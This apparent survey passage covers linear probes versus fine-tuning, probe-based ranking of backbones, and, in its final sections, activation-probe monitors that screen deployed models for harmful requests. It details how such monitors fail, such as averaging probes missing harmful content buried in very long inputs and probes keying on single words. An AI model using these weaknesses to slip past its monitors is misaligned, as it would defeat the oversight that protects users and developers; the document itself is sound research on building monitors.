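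Shen and colleagues applied this to about 180,000 tokens from BERT. They represented word identity with fastText vectors and grammar with parts of speech, grammatical relations and similar features. Leaving out either group increased the unexplained variance, and leaving out the words increased it more. They conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond what the words alone can explain. However, their grammar features include a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which could account for some of the apparent contribution of grammar.

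Experiments on speech models show that the accuracy with which a linear probe decodes a property can be a poor guide to how much of the variance in the hidden states that property explains. In one model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but speech sounds explained more of the variance. In a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although speech sounds explained almost none of the variance there.

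A feature that explains little of the variance can still be important, since a single direction out of 768 may determine the model's answer. The encoding probe is also observational, so it can't show that the model uses a feature. It can separate a concept from a correlate only if the researchers include the correlate and the two vary separately in the data. If every harmful request in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, researchers can't use a regression on that dataset to determine whether the states encode harmfulness or the form of the request.

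### Dividing the gap between readout and representation

Uddin and colleagues' averages allow a rough division of fine-tuning's lead into a readout gap and a representation gap. The table starts with the lead of full fine-tuning over the plain probe and shows how much of it each change to the frozen classifier recovered, in points of accuracy:

| | Development datasets, 512 labels | Development datasets, 8,192 labels | Held-out datasets, 512 labels | Held-out datasets, 8,192 labels |
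|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's lead over the plain probe | 6.0 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Recovered with one prompt template | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Recovered with more templates and layers | 2.4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| Remaining lead over the many-view probe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Remaining lead over the closed-form classifier | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

A prompt and more views recovered 87% of the lead on the development datasets with 512 labels and 57% on the held-out datasets with 8,192 labels. The prompt accounted for nearly all of the 57%.

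A prompt changes the hidden states by changing the text the model processes, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Whatever the prompt recovers was therefore already possible with the frozen model, and the last-layer states without a prompt were a poor measure of what that model could do.

The amounts in the second and third rows depend on the order in which the changes are made. On the development datasets with 512 labels, adding layers first recovers 2.5 points, and then adding templates recovers another 2.7. The table therefore can't show how much each change contributes on its own.

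Fine-tuning's remaining lead over the many-view probe is only an upper limit on how much of its advantage requires changed features. Using the same frozen weights, the closed-form classifier eliminated this remaining lead on the development datasets and reduced it from 2.1 points to 0.4 on the held-out datasets with 8,192 labels.

If the text is recoverable from the frozen states, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, a sufficiently complex classifier could in principle reconstruct the text and then repeat everything the fine-tuned model does. Whether a task requires changed features therefore depends on the set of classifiers considered and the number of labels.

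The upper limit also applies only to the fine-tuned model in the comparison, and prompt-based fine-tuning had a larger lead over the closed-form classifier on the held-out datasets. Uddin and colleagues report 27 ideas that failed to improve the closed-form classifier, including adding labelled examples to the prompt. These failures fit their hypothesis that the lead comes from adapting the hidden states. With 512 labels, the best versions of several kinds of classifier reached about the same estimated accuracy, while more labels and better prompts raised it. This makes it less likely that a different classifier on the same states would close the gap, though a better prompt still might.

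Fine-tuning may have changed the features even if the gap is zero. It may have corrected some errors and introduced as many new ones, or reached the same accuracy by different means.

### Probing before and after fine-tuning

Fitting the same kind of probe before and after fine-tuning is a more direct way to study what fine-tuning changes. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on MNLI, on answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and on parsing, which identifies the grammatical relations between words in a sentence. They then froze each model and trained small neural networks to predict eight linguistic properties. The table shows F1 before fine-tuning and the change in points afterwards for four of these properties. The last column shows the same change for a randomly initialised BERT.

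| Property | Before | After MNLI | After question answering | After parsing | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Role of a phrase in an event | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Relation between two things | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

Most changes were small, so fine-tuning hadn't erased these properties, even where the new task may not have needed them. The only large improvement was in identifying phrase types after fine-tuning on parsing, a closely related task. Fine-tuning on MNLI and question answering mainly changed the top layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the states from about the fifth of 12 layers onwards.

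*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined how the arrangement of hidden states changes across five tasks. Fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original spatial structure. This fits the view that fine-tuning usually makes existing distinctions easier to read rather than building an entirely new set of features. So does Peters and colleagues' finding that logistic regressions on BERT did better at every layer after fine-tuning.

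*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) adds a more unusual test with much larger models. It studies what happens when a strong language model learns from labels produced by a weaker one, which contain errors. These are average accuracies on a set of language tasks:

| Training of the strong model | Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Linear probe on correct labels | 72 |
| Fine-tuning on the weaker model's labels | Linear probe on correct labels | 78 |
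| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The fine-tuned model itself | 82 |

Fine-tuning on weak labels, which contain errors, made the *correct* labels easier to recover with a linear probe, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe on the fine-tuned model also clearly outperformed that model's own predictions. The errors in the weak labels had therefore not destroyed the more accurate distinction in the hidden states.

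One explanation is that the strong model already had useful features for each task, and the weak labels were accurate enough to make those features more prominent. But most weak labels would have been correct, so the model could also have learned something new about the task from them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Its probes also used only the final layer, so adding a prompt or probing an earlier layer might have recovered part of the ten-point gap without fine-tuning.

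A probe that succeeds after fine-tuning doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the feature or pretraining had already encoded it. A large enough network can learn arbitrary labels, such as a random tag for each word, and those labels then become linearly decodable from its last layer even though pretraining never encoded them. To show that fine-tuning created a feature, a study would need good probes to fail on the frozen model, across several prompts and layers and with plenty of labels, and a simple probe to succeed on new texts after fine-tuning. The studies here don't meet that standard. They show that fine-tuning makes task labels easier to decode and preserves much of the earlier structure, but not how much of the improvement comes from new features.

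### Results and the conclusions they allow

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe fits its training texts perfectly | None, if there are fewer texts than dimensions | Whether the label is decodable at all |
| Held-out accuracy is well above simple baselines | The label is linearly decodable on similar data | Whether the model uses it, and whether the probe relies on a correlate |
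| The probe also does well on a control task with random labels | The probe can score well by recognising words, authors or whatever else carries those labels | How much of its accuracy on the real task comes from this |
| The probe matches fine-tuning on held-out data | For that task and number of labels, a linear classifier on the frozen states is as accurate as the fine-tuned model | Whether both rely on the same features, and whether both would work on other data |
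| The plain probe falls short, but a prompt or more layers close the gap | The frozen model could already support the task, and the gap was in the readout | Whether the model uses the same information in its own answers |
| Every frozen classifier tried falls short | The remainder is an upper limit on how much of that model's lead requires changed features | Whether a better prompt or classifier would close it |
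| Removing the property harms the model's output more than removing random directions | The model uses something in those directions for that output | Whether it uses the property or something correlated with it |
| Removing the property does no harm | There is no sign that later steps use it in linear form for that output | Whether earlier layers use it, or later ones use it in another form |
| The property explains variance in the hidden states beyond known correlates | The states vary with the property in ways that those correlates don't explain | Whether an unmeasured correlate is responsible, and whether the model uses it |
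| A probe does better after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning made the label easier to decode | Whether it created a feature or made an existing one more prominent |

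## Using probe scores to predict fine-tuned performance

A probe can also help a developer choose which model to fine-tune. A developer with 30 candidate backbones and enough compute to fine-tune three could fit a probe to each, then fine-tune the three with the best probe scores. The same approach could help in choosing among tasks or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The probe doesn't have to match fine-tuned performance, as long as the same candidates do best on both. Researchers call such shortcuts transferability estimation, and *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys them for language models.

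### Predicting a score or a ranking

A developer can predict a model's accuracy after fine-tuning, F, from its probe accuracy, P, by fitting a line, F ≈ a + bP, to models for which both are already known. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

Choosing a model requires only the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of n models agree:

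ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no overall relation and −1 the reverse order. The following five models are invented:

| Invented model | Probe accuracy (%) | Rank | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 1 | 91 | 3 |
| B | 86 | 2 | 93 | 1 |
| C | 84 | 3 | 92 | 2 |
| D | 81 | 4 | 90 | 4 |
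| E | 78 | 5 | 89 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The probe scores also put eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. But A, the model with the highest probe score, is only third after fine-tuning, with accuracy 2 points below the best model's. Fine-tuning both A and B would have found the best model.

The best-fitting line through these points has an RMSE of 0.9 points, yet it still puts A first. When models are close together, small errors in predicted scores can change their ranking. Conversely, if every model gained exactly 10 points from fine-tuning, the probe scores would all be 10 points too low but would rank the models perfectly. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence, since a random ranking would reach a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time.

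### Predicting scores on language-understanding tasks

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether probe scores could predict fine-tuned performance across 25 small language models. Five were ordinary pretrained models, such as RoBERTa-base. The researchers made the other 20 by training four of these five on scrambled Wikipedia text to damage them.

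The probes tested seven linguistic properties, such as the tense of a sentence or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, rather than the labels of the target tasks. Probing each property at each of 12 layers gave 84 scores per model. A linear regression then used three of those scores to predict the model's fine-tuned accuracy on each of six tasks. Its RMSE was 42% to 81% lower than that of a regression on three random numbers, depending on the task, and 66% lower on average. Fine-tuning on all six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours.

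Those reductions are probably too optimistic. For each task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 possible sets of three scores and reported the best. With only 25 models, some sets would fit well by chance. Using the scores from all 12 layers for a single property involved less searching and reduced RMSE by 38% to 43% on average. On RTE, one of the six tasks, the results ranged from a 31% reduction to a 20% increase. Including damaged models also makes prediction easier than in a typical choice between backbones, because some of them are clearly worse than others. The regression also needs fine-tuned scores from a couple of dozen models before it can predict another model's score.

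*Evidence > Intuition* (2022) comes closer to ordinary probing by ranking encoders with LogME, a formula that estimates how well a linear model on frozen states can explain the target labels. LogME was useful for choosing encoders, but its predictions were noticeably less accurate for fully fine-tuned encoders, whose states had moved away from the frozen ones. The paper recommends a longer shortlist when the task is very different from pretraining.

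Fine-tuned performance can be hard to predict among models of the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a one-billion-weight model and tried to predict, without hidden-state probes, which of each pair would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with lower perplexity, meaning the one better at predicting the next token, was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs, which is worse than guessing at random. One likely reason is that some variants were trained to fill in missing spans of text, which may help fine-tuning without improving next-token prediction. The best single indicator for each type of task was wrong in 23% to 30% of pairs, and a classifier that combined five indicators was wrong in about 25%. Pairs with similar fine-tuned scores were the hardest to predict.

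### A better probe but a worse fine-tuned model

The clearest reversal in ranking comes from computer vision. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares two pretraining methods on ImageNet classification, using the same large architecture for both. The masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct the missing pixels of images that are 75% hidden, while MoCo v3 learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image. MoCo v3 had higher accuracy with a linear probe (77.6% to 75.8%), but the masked autoencoder had higher accuracy after fine-tuning (85.9% to 84.1%).

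A smaller architecture shows the same pattern across four pretraining methods. The probe scores come from a comparison in *Stare at What You See* (2022), and the fine-tuned scores come from He and colleagues.

| Pretraining method | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 |

The rank correlation between probe scores and fine-tuned scores is −0.63, but four models are too few to establish a negative relation, and their fine-tuned scores differ by at most 0.8 points. Still, BEiT was slightly more accurate than DINO after fine-tuning, even though its probe was 21.5 points less accurate.

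Another experiment by He and colleagues helps explain this. A masked autoencoder consists of an encoder, which becomes the backbone, and a decoder, which reconstructs the pixels and is discarded after pretraining. Increasing the decoder's depth from one layer to eight raised the probe's accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but raised fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the last layers of the encoder have to do more of the reconstruction, which makes them less useful for recognising objects. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to recognition, while a probe has to use the last layer's output as it is.

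Training only the last of the encoder's 24 layers raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Because the other layers stayed frozen, the trained layer acted as a non-linear classifier on the 23rd layer's hidden states. Much of the probe's deficit therefore came from failing to extract information that those states already contained. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) found a similar result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where training only the last layer came within 2% of the best accuracy.

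Fine-tuning a single layer was also enough to put the masked autoencoder ahead of MoCo v3, so partial fine-tuning, unlike the linear probe, would have ranked these two models correctly.

### Thirty backbones with a probe and with LoRA

A much larger study, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), tested 30 image encoders on two security tasks. One was detecting presentation attacks, in which someone holds a printed photo or a screen up to a face-recognition camera. The other was detecting morphs, images that blend two people's faces so that either person can use the same identity document.

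They trained a linear probe and a LoRA classifier on every encoder. The error rate below averages the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine faces rejected. Three-quarters of the tests used a different dataset from the one used in training.

| | Presentation attacks | Morphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between probe and LoRA | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Encoder with the best probe | InternViT-6B | EVA-CLIP-8B |
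| Its rank after LoRA | 26th | 3rd |
| Its error after LoRA | 30.0% | 6.3% |
| Lowest error after LoRA, all 30 encoders | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Lowest error after LoRA, top three by probe | 15.0% | 3.7% |

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues conclude that choosing by linear probe alone would have selected the wrong encoder for both tasks. On presentation attacks, using the probe's top choice would have doubled the error rate. But a shortlist of the probe's top three would have worked very well. On presentation attacks, its second choice was only 0.1 points worse than the best encoder. On morphs, its top three were also the top three after LoRA, although the overall correlation was lower. A correlation over all 30 encoders depends heavily on the order of the mediocre ones, which doesn't matter to someone looking for the best.

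Differences between datasets don't explain the disagreement. When training and test images came from the same presentation-attack dataset, the published error rates give a similar rank correlation, about 0.53. Choosing the wrong encoder mattered much less there, however, since InternViT-6B had an error of 0.7% after LoRA, compared with 0.3% for the best encoder.

### Why the rankings diverge

One reason linear probe scores can mispredict fine-tuned performance is that some features are present but not linearly decodable, as in the masked autoencoder. The probe score is too low when a backbone's useful features need one more non-linear step.

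Differences in width may also matter. Larger backbones usually have wider hidden states, which give a linear classifier more dimensions in which to separate the classes. Width should be less of an advantage after fine-tuning, which can rearrange narrower states. The face study is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. An encoder's size correlated with its error at −0.36 and −0.34 on the two tasks with a probe, but only at −0.11 and −0.19 after LoRA. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level.

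Backbones also differ in how much they gain from fine-tuning, which a probe on the frozen states can't measure. On presentation-attack datasets not used in training, LoRA reduced the error of the encoder from LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 38.9% to 19.8%, but raised that of InternViT-6B from 32.0% to 39.8%. Part of this difference may come from the LoRA settings, because Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used the same ones for all 30 backbones, and some may have needed different ones.

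Probe scores stop being informative near their ceiling. With 400 test texts, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so models that differ by half a point will often be ranked in the wrong order by chance. Scores can reach this ceiling early in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, for the difference between sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy across layers was 94.2% after 4,000 training steps and only 95.3% after 36,000, so this probe would have been almost useless for choosing a checkpoint from that period.

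Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much random noise the hidden states can take before the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. After accuracy had levelled off, this "critical noise" still fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. But most of that fall reflected changes in the scale of the hidden states. After rescaling, critical noise was almost flat, at 13.8 and 15.0.

Critical noise differed between three models that were LoRA-trained on different texts, even though their probe accuracies were all between 74% and 75%. The model trained on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise (1.37 after rescaling) than the other two (1.75 and 1.87), but the difference was barely significant. The study also didn't test whether critical noise predicts performance after fine-tuning on a new task, so a harder probing task is a safer way to deal with a ceiling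 in probe accuracy.

### Comparing tasks on a single backbone

Probe scores predict fine-tuned performance much better when the backbone stays the same and only the task changes. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 relations that language models learn in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Every place in Europe might go with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places without explaining the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could give the right word for Munich only by using what it had learned about the two cities in pretraining.

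Before fine-tuning, a linear probe predicted the original answer, here the continent, from the hidden state at the place name. In 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the probe's accuracy across the 70 relations had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new names. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and training examples, how often the names appear in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original fact.

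Holding the backbone constant removes differences in width, architecture and pretraining, which probably explains much of the contrast with the vision results. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A developer could reasonably use probes to judge which of several labelling schemes or datasets a given model is likely to learn well, but the result doesn't show that probes can be used to choose between models. The labels were also arbitrary by design, and the relation may be weaker for tasks with meaningful label names.

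### Predicting scores during training

To track a model's progress during training, Liu, Lun and colleagues trained probes to estimate how often a checkpoint would answer a question correctly (*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, April 2026). For each training question, they sampled several answers from the checkpoint and calculated the share that were correct. The probe learned to predict this share from the checkpoint's hidden states for the question alone. Averaging its predictions over a set of test questions gives an estimated benchmark score.

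This probe predicts whether the model will succeed on a question, rather than a property of the text such as its sentiment, so the correct label for a question can change from one checkpoint to the next. It estimates how well the checkpoint performs now, not how well it would perform after fine-tuning.

The best version of the probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the backbone and adds the backbone's hidden states at each layer to its own. On a checkpoint of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3, its AUROC averaged 0.789 over six benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. A linear probe reached 0.581, although Di Cicco's linear probe did much better on programming tasks.

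The larger probe also worked on later checkpoints. It was trained at step 200,000 and still had an AUROC of 0.751 on the final checkpoint. It cut the time per evaluation from about 47 minutes to three, although Liu and colleagues first had to sample eight answers to each of almost 30,000 training questions.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions for one checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints requires accurate average scores, and a test with deliberately damaged models suggests that the probe's averages are less reliable than its ranking of questions. Adding random noise to one checkpoint's weights lowered its real score from 49.8% to 29.2%, while the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe ranked the two versions correctly but missed most of the decline, even though its AUROC on the damaged model was still 0.760. It could therefore help detect a serious problem, but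 a developer would need a full evaluation to learn how serious it was.

### Checking the ranking before relying on it

Probing every candidate and fine-tuning a few is a reasonable compromise:

1. Fit a probe for the target task to every candidate, using the same labelled examples and a prompt that suits the model. Search several layers.
2. If the best scores are close to the ceiling, use harder examples. If the candidates differ greatly in width, repeat the comparison with every state reduced to the same number of dimensions. Mehri and Schütze use 16, though so few may lose information when there are many classes.
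3. Fine-tune the top two or three candidates and a few others spread over the rest of the range, with a fair search for settings on each.
4. Compare the two rankings on development data. Three models will agree perfectly by chance one time in six, and five models one time in 120.
5. If they agree, choose the best fine-tuned model. If a candidate from the middle or bottom of the range beats the favourites, fine-tune more candidates or screen them again by training only their last layer.

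If a developer fine-tuned only the probe's top-ranked backbones, step 4 could not detect a backbone that the probe had underrated. The presentation-attack results show how the check works. Suppose a developer had fine-tuned the encoders that the probe ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 10th, 20th and 30th. Their errors after LoRA were 30.0%, 15.0%, 16.4%, 15.7%, 29.6% and 29.4%, respectively. The rank correlation is 0.03, and the encoder ranked 1st has the highest error of the six, so the developer would know not to trust the rest of the ranking. They would also already have an encoder whose error is within 0.1 points of the lowest among all 30.

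## Choosing a classifier to monitor a deployed model

A deployed model already computes hidden states for every request, so a probe can use them to screen for harmful requests. A separate fine-tuned classifier has to process the same text again.

A probe takes far less computation than a separate classifier when the monitored model is already running. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that an attention probe on the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with eight billion weights takes about 16 billion. The probe's figure excludes the computation needed to produce the hidden states. For a task such as sorting an archive of documents, running the 70-billion-weight model just to feed a probe would take about nine times as much computation as running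 the smaller classifier.

### What the low cost depends on

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model. When the developer replaces or retrains that model, the same text produces different states, so the developer has to run the new model over the labelled texts, fit a new probe and choose new thresholds. This takes little compute, but it requires keeping the texts and not just the saved states. A separate classifier uses only the text, so it can also monitor the new model, although its error rates may change if users or the model start to write differently.

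A monitor also can't put a question before the text without changing what the deployed model responds to. It can add one at the end, but the deployed model then has to process the extra tokens, so the prompted probes that did so well in earlier comparisons need some extra compute here.

Finally, the serving software has to make the model's hidden states available to the probe. Many systems store intermediate results for text that recurs across requests and skip most of the computation for those tokens, so their hidden states aren't recomputed. A probe that uses every token therefore needs its running score stored too, which takes little space. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its score after each new token by keeping only two numbers per attention head.

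### Probes, retrained layers and separate models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared several ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family stood in for the deployed model. They compared five approaches:

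- *Mean probe.* A logistic regression on the average hidden state over all tokens.
- *Moving-average probe.* The same weights, applied to each token separately.
- *Suffix probe.* A logistic regression on the last token of a question added after the prompt.
- *Partial fine-tuning.* Retraining the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers to complete the added question with "harmful" or "not".
- *Separate models.* Fine-tuned models that cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% or 25% as much to run as the largest one, and a fully fine-tuned copy of the largest one.

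The moving-average probe turns each token's score into a number between 0 and 1, smooths these numbers and takes the highest value:

sₜ = σ(w·hₜ)

EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁

final score = maxₜ EMAₜ

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row are harmful. If w·hₜ is 4 for those ten and −2 for the rest, the mean is −1.94, which gives a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.12 for an entirely harmless prompt. The probability from the moving average reaches 0.98 by the tenth harmful token.

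The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including kinds not found in the training data. The metric was a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Cost (% of the deployed model's) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Worse than the separate model costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between the separate models costing 2% and 9% |
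| Suffix probe | 3 | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About level with the separate model costing 25% |

The compute estimates for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the architecture of its models. But a probe clearly takes far less compute than even a small separate model, and one extra layer takes far less than a model a quarter the size of the monitored one.

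Retraining more than one layer did not clearly improve performance, and all the partly trained models performed slightly worse than the fully fine-tuned one. Training a single layer on frozen states therefore closed most of the gap between the probes and full fine-tuning. This suggests that most of the gap was a readout gap, much as in He and colleagues' experiment with images.

Validation loss was a poor guide to these results. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on the last 100 batches of training data, before the models had seen them. The partly trained models had much higher losses than fully trained models with the same test performance, and similar losses to much smaller models that did far worse on the test. A developer who chose by validation loss would have rejected one of the best options. The proposed explanation is that a large backbone generalises better to unfamiliar prompts,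 which a validation set from the training source can't measure. The loss also penalises badly calibrated probabilities, while the test measured only how well each classifier ranked the prompts.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the separate models. Each was pretrained on an amount of data proportional to its size, and a small model trained for longer, or trained to imitate a larger one, might do better without needing more compute to run.

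### When inputs are much longer than the training texts

The mean probe's weakness becomes much more serious with very long inputs, as Kramár and colleagues found in their January 2026 study of Gemini. They trained probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on very long inputs, most of which were ordinary computer code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

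| Classifier | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long inputs flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Rolling attention probe, highest token | 1.7 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.50 |
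| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 2.21 |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

Learned attention alone did not solve the problem. Suppose one harmful token has an attention score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. The harmful token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000, because the small weights on the other tokens add up.

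The rolling attention probe avoids this by computing a separate weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

Here αⱼ is token j's attention weight and vⱼ is its contribution to the class score. The probe takes the highest v̄ₜ in the text, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage's score. In the "highest token" version, each attention head instead contributes its highest single-token value.

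Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each window had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a misleadingly high score, about 0.01% of texts with 1,000 windows would trigger a false alarm, compared with about 9% of texts with 900,000. This is probably why the linear moving-average probe flagged so many harmless long inputs.

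The rolling probes aren't linear, because they first pass every hidden state through a small neural network. The ordinary attention probe had the same kind of network and still missed 88% of the long attacks, so the rolling probes' improvement came from their pooling. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On other datasets, the same training procedure gave linear probes a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression.

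Training on long inputs also works, but it took 22 times as much compute. The rolling probes had nearly the same overall error after training only on the shorter texts.

### Did a probe beat every language model?

The Gemini study states that the rolling probe with the highest-token rule outperforms all the language models, but its main table contradicts this. The probe's overall error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose error was 3.71%. The fourth version of the paper by Kramár and colleagues has the same contradiction. Recomputing the averages from the published weights and error rates gives different totals, but Flash still has the lowest error.

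An appendix gives results with missed attacks weighted only a fifth as much. Two rolling probes then have the lowest errors, 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe named in the text is a different one, with an error of 0.95%. Changing the weights helps probes partly because the researchers could choose new thresholds for them, while the prompted models gave fixed yes-or-no answers. The best classifier therefore depends on how serious missed attacks are relative to false alarms.

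The results of this study show that a probe can perform nearly as well as a capable prompted model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They can't show how a probe compares with a fine-tuned monitor, because all the language models in the study were prompted rather than fine-tuned.

### Fine-tuned monitors for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested both probes and fine-tuned classifiers as monitors for "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's response could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, and fine-tuned four smaller models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The training data were synthetic, and the tests used six other datasets, including medical notes and chats with assistants.

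The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They beat the fine-tuned models with one billion weights and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B tended to do better than the probes. Gemma's low score may be due to how it was trained, since results for the larger fine-tuned models varied a lot between random seeds and were sensitive to the training settings. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

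Averaging worked well here, unlike in the Gemini study. The mean probe was one of the three best designs, while the last-token probe consistently did poorly. The texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and judging the stakes often required the whole conversation.

A few labelled examples from the setting where a monitor will be used can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues clearly improved their probes by adding 32 such examples to the synthetic training data, and with more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned monitors didn't get the same extra examples, so the improvement isn't evidence that probes adapt better than fine-tuned classifiers.

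The probes also depended partly on individual words. One harmless message about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit counted as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which human annotators mostly agreed with.

### The cost of two stages

A developer doesn't have to choose between a probe and a more accurate classifier. In a two-stage system, a probe screens everything and forwards a fraction f of inputs to the second classifier. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages per input, the average cost is

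C = C₁ + f C₂

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% of the compute of a full pass through the deployed model and forwards 5% of inputs to a classifier the same size as that model. The average compute per input is then 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of a full pass. The second stage accounts for nearly all of this, so reducing the probe's compute would barely change the total. Forwarding half as many inputs would reduce it to 2.6%. Forwarding the original 5% to a classifier that uses 25% of the compute of a full pass would reduce it to 1.35%.

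The system flags an input only if the probe forwards it and the second classifier flags it, which reduces false flags but adds missed cases. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, the probe might forward 95 of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. If the second classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the system catches about 86 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. A better second classifier could not recover the five harmful requests that the probe didn't forward.

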